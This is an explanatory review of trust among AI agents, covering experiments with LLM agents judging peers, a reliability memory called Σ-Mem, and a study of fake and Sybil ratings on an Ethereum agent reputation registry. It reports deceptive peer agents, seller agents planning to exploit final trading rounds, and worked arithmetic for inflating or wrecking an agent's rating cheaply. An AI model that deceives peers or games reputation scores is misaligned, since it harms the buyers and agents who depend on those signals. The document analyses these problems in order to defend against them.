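| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8 | 84.4 | 97.8 | 66.7 |

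On GPQA, the three larger models still named the reliable peer 85 to 92.5 per cent of the time. The two small models did so only 40 to 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

The small models probably struggle because the history doesn't show which past answers were correct. If it did, the problem would be trivial, because after five questions a beta score would be 0.86 for the reliable peer and 0.14 for each of the others. Instead, the model has to work out the correct answers itself, and a small model often can't do this for graduate-level science. It therefore judges its peers worst in the subjects where their help would be most useful. Qwen 3-8B answered 52.5 per cent of the GPQA questions correctly when it worked alone and 50.0 per cent with four peers and their histories.

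GPT-5-mini did not always act on its trust, a gap much like the one in the negotiations. It named the reliable peer almost every time, and that peer was always right, so copying the peer it named would have given about 99 per cent correct answers, but GPT-5-mini got 87.8 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash followed its chosen peer and got 97.8 per cent.

But GPT-5-mini's independence helped when the reliable peer began giving wrong answers. Its accuracy fell by 9 points, while Gemini's fell by 31. When Gemini wrote a free summary instead of naming one peer, its accuracy fell by 50 points, from 96.7 to 46.7 per cent. How closely a model should follow a trusted peer depends on how likely that peer is to change, and five past answers are weak evidence of that. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a peer with a good history may later fail or come under an attacker's control.

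The test sets were small, with 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, so the size of the gain for any one model is uncertain. A single GPQA question is worth 2.5 points. The evidence that using history helps against deceptive peers is stronger, since most of the models benefited. The benefit was less consistent when the peers were four different models all trying to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing in that test, probably because the strongest peer was another copy of Gemini 3 Flash.

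### A memory for who is good at what

An agent doesn't have to judge its peers' past answers itself if it later learns which were right, for example by seeing whether a program passes its tests or a part fits. In *Σ-Mem*, Feng, Yang and Poria (2026) built a memory of peers' reliability for this situation. A central model receives answers from several peers and chooses one. An outside source then marks every peer's answer right or wrong, and the memory updates.

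The memory takes account of the kind of task. The central model turns each question into a direction, a list of numbers arranged so that similar questions point in similar directions. For each peer, the memory keeps a square table of numbers, M, and updates it after every question:

M ← γ × M + η × c × φφᵀ

Here φ is the question's direction, c is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, γ is a forgetting factor, and η sets the size of each update. To score the peer on a new question with direction ψ, the system computes ψᵀMψ. Multiplying this out gives

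score = η × sum over past questions of γ^age × c × similarity²

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the old question and the new one. The score is therefore the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, with less weight on questions that are old or unlike the new one. A right answer to a question with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.81 before fading, while a wrong answer to one with a similarity of 0.2 subtracts only 0.04. In the running example, C's many bolts would hardly affect its score for castings, and the buyer wouldn't have to decide in advance where one category ends and the next begins.

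Scoring peers by the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones favours those with longer records, as it does in EigenTrust. This does no harm here because every peer answers every question, but it would in a market where some suppliers get more orders than others.

A second table records which peers tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. The system uses it to adjust its estimate for each peer based on its estimates for related peers. This usually improved accuracy, by up to about 3 points.

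The system's main way of using the memory is to prompt the central model to judge whether to trust each peer's answer, while adding that peer's record to the model's internal signals. It can also send a question straight to the peer with the highest score, or use the scores to weight the peers' votes.

Feng and colleagues tested five Qwen models as the central model on 2,685 questions. The three peers had different strengths: Gemma 3 4B in mathematics, Phi-4-mini in answering questions from documents, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B in programming. To make reliability shift, they took questions that the strongest peer had answered correctly and swapped its answer with a weaker peer's wrong one. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers as the share of swapped questions grows. The beta method gives each peer one score for all subjects and picks the peer with the highest. The last row shows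 the result of always choosing the peer that turned out to be best overall.

| Method | None swapped | 50% swapped | 70% swapped | 90% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B alone | 61.0 | 52.9 | 50.5 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with Σ-Mem | 63.9 | 56.4 | 62.7 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 66.5 | 68.9 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with Σ-Mem | 71.8 | 66.0 | 71.4 | 77.0 |
| Beta scores | 51.4 | 58.2 | 67.3 | 75.2 |
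| Best single peer | 55.7 | 62.9 | 69.7 | 75.8 |

The smallest model needed the memory most. Without it, the model chose the first peer's answer more than 1,800 times in every test, no matter how unreliable that peer had become.

Σ-Mem's largest gain overstates its advantage over beta scores. With no swaps, each peer was good at something different, and every version of Σ-Mem beat the single beta score by at least 12 points. With 90 per cent swapped, Qwen2.5-Coder was by far the best peer overall, and the beta score's two counters per peer were enough to identify it. Beta scores then beat Σ-Mem for three of the five central models. They might have done even better with slower forgetting, since their forgetting factor of 0.9 limited their memory to about ten questions. A fairer comparison would have included separate beta scores for mathematics, documents and programming, but Feng and colleagues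 did not include these in this test.

With half of the questions swapped, Σ-Mem made four of the five central models less accurate than they were alone. Feng and colleagues say this is not a failure of the memory, which correctly recorded a conflicting history. The record was correct, but a truster also needs to know when its record is too conflicting to rely on. Wang and Singh's certainty measure falls when outcomes conflict, and a similar measure might help the central model decide when to trust its own reading of the answers instead.

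On 17,403 questions from six other collections, the five central models averaged 57.7 per cent correct alone and 60.6 per cent with Σ-Mem. A simple majority vote among the peers got 59.1 per cent. Weighting the votes by the memory's scores raised this to about 61 per cent, without asking the central model to judge any answers. These gains are modest, and they depend on someone marking the answers. When the researchers revealed the marks for only a share of the questions, starting at 5 per cent, accuracy rose with that share.

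### Reputation through gossip

None of these agents share their opinions with each other. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let language-model agents do so. Their system, RepuNet, is for social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by exploiting the others but all do worse if everyone does so. Cooperation among such agents can collapse without some remedy.

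In RepuNet, each agent forms reputations of others from its own encounters and from gossip, meaning witness reports in ordinary language. Agents also use what they have experienced and heard to choose partners, which changes the network of contacts. In three scenarios, ranging from classical dilemmas to more realistic ones, agents with reputations kept cooperating. They behaved better and chose partners with good reputations.

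Choosing better partners protects an agent even if the others never change, as long as some of them are reliable. Good behaviour that depends on reputation lasts only while an agent expects others to hear about what it does and to care. The sellers in the experiment by Lei and colleagues, for example, planned to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them.

Gossip also has to be interpreted twice, first by the witness, who decides what happened in its own encounter, and then by the listener, who decides what the witness meant. A hard bargainer from the negotiation study could honestly tell others that the saboteur was predictable and reliable, and a listener could still draw the wrong conclusion. A deviation test or a TRAVOS-style discount could reduce the weight of the bargainer's reports, but only after someone had converted its words into a number.

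## What happened when a public reputation registry for AI agents opened?

On 29 January 2026, a registry opened on the Ethereum blockchain where anyone can publish a number about an AI agent for all other agents to read. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company can alter or delete its entries. The registry follows *ERC-8004*, a standard that De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed for agents that belong to different organisations and have no reason yet to trust each other, like the buyer and D.

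### What the registry records

The standard describes three registries, each run by a program stored on the blockchain:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file with its name, description and the addresses of its services.
- The reputation registry stores feedback. Each record holds a number, optional tags for what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with details.
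- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who runs the same computation again.

Only the identity and reputation registries are in use on the main networks studied so far. Live Bitcoin News reported at the launch that the validation registry was still under technical review, and *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*, from the documentation of Base, another blockchain, lists only the other two.

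An identity in the registry is a token that its owner can sell or give away, along with the feedback attached to it, so a good record under D's number doesn't show that the firm that earned it still runs D. *Tempting the Agent* describes this as protocol identity without economic identity. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should also tie together the operator, the model or software version and the tasks the agent may perform. That would help when an owner quietly replaces an agent's model.

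The rules on feedback became looser before the launch. In the first draft, a supplier had to authorise a customer's feedback when accepting the job. A later draft from Ethereum Improvement Proposals kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The programs that went live have neither restriction. Any account can rate any agent except one that it owns or operates, and the score can be as large as 10^38, positive or negative.

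Without authorisation, a customer can complain even if the supplier objects, but so can a rival that has never ordered anything. As the later draft acknowledges, authorisation would not have stopped false praise, since D's owner could authorise its own fake customers.

De Rossi and colleagues left scoring to others because they wanted to keep complex calculations off the blockchain and expected scoring services, auditors and insurers to build on the shared feedback. The reputation program offers only a plain average, and a truster that asks for one must list the reviewers whose ratings it wants included. The standard's title, *Trustless Agents*, can be misleading. QuickNode, which runs an online explorer for the registry, explains that "trustless" describes the infrastructure. Readers don't need to trust a central platform to see an agent's record, but the agent may still be unreliable.

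### Who registered?

Xiong, Li and colleagues studied the registry on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from its launch to 13 May 2026. They published the study, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, in June 2026 and revised it in October.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
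| Agents with any feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders, and only a fifth had any feedback. Of the registered agents, 49,187 shared the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent", almost all of them on BSC. Bulk registration can have an innocent explanation, though. For example, an account linked to a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate accounts.

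Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before an agent can use it as a trust score. The ratings must be comparable, a few dishonest reviewers must not be able to move the average at will, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than the manipulator can gain.

### Are the ratings comparable?

Reviewers use the same field for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. If one customer scores D at 5 out of 5 and another scores it at 95 out of 100, D's average is 50, although both were very satisfied.

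A truster can average only the records with one tag, but the standard doesn't set a scale for each tag. On Ethereum, the 19 records tagged "review" have a median of 4 and a mean of 36.5, because some reviewers rated out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were revenue figures.

Xiong and colleagues also compared the scores of 159 agents that had feedback on both BSC and Base. The correlation was 0.05, so an agent's score on one chain was almost no help in predicting its score on the other. This could happen even if every reviewer were honest, since reviewers on the two chains measure different things.

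### How easily can a reviewer move the average?

If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating moves the average to a target τ if its value is

(n + 1) × τ − n × m

Suppose D has 20 ratings averaging 80 and its owner wants an average of 90. A single rating of 21 × 90 − 20 × 80 = 290 would raise it to 90, and the program accepts that rating. A single rating can also lower an average. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

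A truster can prevent this by treating any value above 100 as 100 and any value below 0 as 0. The attacker then needs several ratings of 100:

number of ratings = n × (τ − m) ÷ (100 − τ)

For D, this is 20 × 10 ÷ 10 = 20, so 20 more ratings of 100 would raise the average from 80 to 90. Damaging a good score takes fewer ratings; seven ratings of 0 would bring D's average below 60.

Few agents have 20 or more ratings. When only ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100 are counted, the median agent on each chain needed one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. Between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer.

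The plain average also has no prior, but the program returns both the average and the number of ratings, so a truster could add a prior itself.

### Did the reviewers deal with the agents?

A reviewer can attach a proof of payment or a task identifier to its feedback, but the program doesn't require or check this evidence. On Ethereum, 98.7 per cent of records had no such evidence, compared with 100.0 per cent on BSC and 99.3 per cent on Base.

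Some reviewers may have paid for a service without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether the reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of payment that the x402 protocol uses. Only 6.2 per cent had, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the feedback. This doesn't prove that the other reviewers invented their ratings, because they could have used free services or paid from a different account. But 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had no registration file, so the registry listed no service from those agents for reviewers to try.

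Some feedback is worthless no matter who wrote it. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows that an agent on Ethereum received a rating of 100 for "privacy" on 6 February. The accompanying comment, "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments", doesn't mention the agent or anything it did. QuickNode also shows that a different agent, on Base, received the same rating, tag and comment a day earlier.

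### What does a false rating cost?

A reviewer pays only the blockchain's transaction fee, which was typically $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. Because the median agent needs only one rating to reach an average of 90, these fees are also the median cost of manipulating an agent's average on each chain.

Among agents on Base whose income Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a false rating. The comparison is rough because an agent's past income isn't what an attacker would gain by changing its score. The study doesn't show that false ratings have cost any buyer money, and the researchers leave that question to future work. But a false rating costs only about a quarter of a cent, so even a very small gain would make manipulation worthwhile.

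### Which reviewers were working together?

A new blockchain account needs cryptocurrency to pay fees, and the ledger shows which account sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers that shared a source as probable Sybil identities and recalculated the agents' scores without those reviewers' feedback.

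| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score for agents with some feedback left | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

Two reviewers can share a funding source without knowing each other. For example, if both bought their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange, the exchange may have paid both from the same account. The researchers ignored funders that were programs, but an exchange's ordinary account would still link its customers, as would the account of a platform that gives new users a little money for fees. The study reports no false-positive rate.

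On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 713 of the 770 records that include a payment proof. That is 92.6 per cent, the same share as for records with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a proof means little, since reviewers can enter whatever they like. But they also traced 668 of the proofs to real payments into a single escrow account, which holds a customer's money until the job is done. Only 57 of the records with proofs came from unflagged reviewers, so at least 611 of the flagged records cite a real payment. The purchases could be staged or the proofs copied, but some of these records could also come from honest customers whose accounts the same platform funded.

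The method can also miss coordinated reviewers. On Base, one operator used a program to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the accounts did nothing afterwards. This pattern is much stronger evidence of coordination than a shared funder, but the flagging rule would normally miss these accounts because a program funded them.

The result for BSC depends less on borderline cases. One group of 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all the feedback on that chain, and 73 per cent of the group's ratings were exactly 70. Flagged reviewers on BSC also tended to lower agents' scores, so scores rose without their ratings. The group could be an automated rating service rather than a fraud, but a buyer should still count 20 accounts under common control as one reviewer.

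On Ethereum, the flagged feedback looks more like deliberate promotion. It affected 81 per cent of the rated agents that offered a service, which are the ones a buyer would consider. It raised the median score by 15.9 points among such agents that also had other feedback.

### Was anyone supposed to trust the average?

The designers can fairly reply that they never offered the raw average as a trust signal. In the standard, they warn that Sybil identities can distort an unfiltered average, require the truster to choose which reviewers to count, and leave it to others to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge all this and revised their paper after hearing from the standard's proposers at Ethereum.

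This answers part of the criticism, because a stranger's rating of 290 can't affect a buyer that counts only reviewers it already trusts. But the average reviewer on Ethereum had rated only 2.5 agents, so the buyer is unlikely to know anyone who has rated D. Xiong and colleagues say that the expected systems for judging reviewers don't exist yet. Outside scoring services have the same problem if they start from the same unreliable feedback.

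SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, written for developers, suggests relying on a trusted provider for a particular measure, such as whether an agent responds when contacted. That seems sensible for anything a program can easily test from outside. It would be less useful for judging D's castings, because the provider would have to buy some first.

Another objection is that much of what agents do never appears on a blockchain. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David examined the Ethereum registry up to 9 June 2026 and found that about 95 per cent of agents had received no client feedback and that agents rarely rated each other. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether a trust network might exist unseen, if agents mostly coordinate and evaluate each other elsewhere. OB-David agreed that this was a significant limitation, especially on Ethereum, where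 fees are high.

The objection is a good reason not to conclude that agents don't deal with each other. But it doesn't make the registry more useful to the buyer, which can't use experience that nobody recorded.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend changes for the next revision of the standard. Each tag should have a fixed unit and range. The program should use a median or a trimmed mean instead of a plain average. It should also limit how much each reviewer can contribute, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Feedback should refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or the summary should at least count verified and unverified feedback separately. They also recommend making scores cost more to influence when more money is at stake, and adding a default filter that groups reviewers by who funded them. They have not built or tested these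 changes together.

Using the median would make a single rating of −155,000 harmless, but it wouldn't stop a batch of high ratings from inflating a score. If D has 20 ratings of exactly 80, another 20 ratings of 100 raise both its median and its mean to 90. Limiting each reviewer doesn't prevent this if D's owner can cheaply create 20 reviewers. The more important repairs therefore link accounts to their owners or make each rating expensive.

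*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a score that combines an agent's feedback from several blockchains. It halves the score of an agent with one rating, and this penalty shrinks gradually to zero at 1,024 ratings. This is reasonable for short records if the ratings are genuine. But at the fee Xiong and colleagues measured on Base, 1,024 fake ratings would cost about $2.76, while an honest newcomer might need years to collect that many.

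Other proposals tie feedback to completed jobs. In *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the customer deposits the payment in escrow, the supplier submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the job is complete. The result can then feed into the supplier's reputation. This would make it harder to rate a job that never existed, but D's owner could still stage a job if it also controlled the customer and the evaluator.

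In the discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, the developers of a system called AgentBond propose that suppliers also deposit money, which they lose if reviewers rule against them in a dispute. AgentBond computes reputation from completed jobs, disputes and lost deposits. Suppliers could still fake a reputation by staging jobs, although the developers say this is impossible because every item is a blockchain transaction. Staged jobs are real transactions too. But a deposit can compensate a cheated customer even when the score was wrong.

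Requiring proof of payment could also exclude honest customers. Another developer in the thread describes companies that keep their cryptocurrency with a regulated custodian. The custodian signs the payment, so the feedback builds up under the custodian's key instead of the agent's identity, and the company loses this history if it changes custodians. A proposed fix is a certificate that lets the custodian sign on the agent's behalf. The flow scores of Ramji and colleagues don't use ratings and need no change to the protocol, but they also depend on knowing which account paid.

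### More registrations, few independent raters

The registry has grown quickly. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), released in April, contains 980 feedback records from 197 accounts, and no reviewer had withdrawn a rating. Jin and Chen analysed 386,665 registered identities in *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), published in June. By about the end of November, ASPERN, a commercial data provider, counted 2,358,039 registrations across Ethereum-compatible blockchains. These counts cover different sets of blockchains, so they give only a rough idea of the growth rate.

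Many of the newer agents also seem to be inactive. On 30 November, ASPERN contacted 2,088 computers that were supposed to host agents, and only 279 responded successfully.

ASPERN had collected 911,582 ratings by then, of which ten accounts had written 34 per cent. Of the 236,802 agents with any rating, 217,859, or 92 per cent, had exactly one rater. For those agents, a buyer can't compare reviewers or look for outliers, and a median reflects only that one reviewer's opinion.
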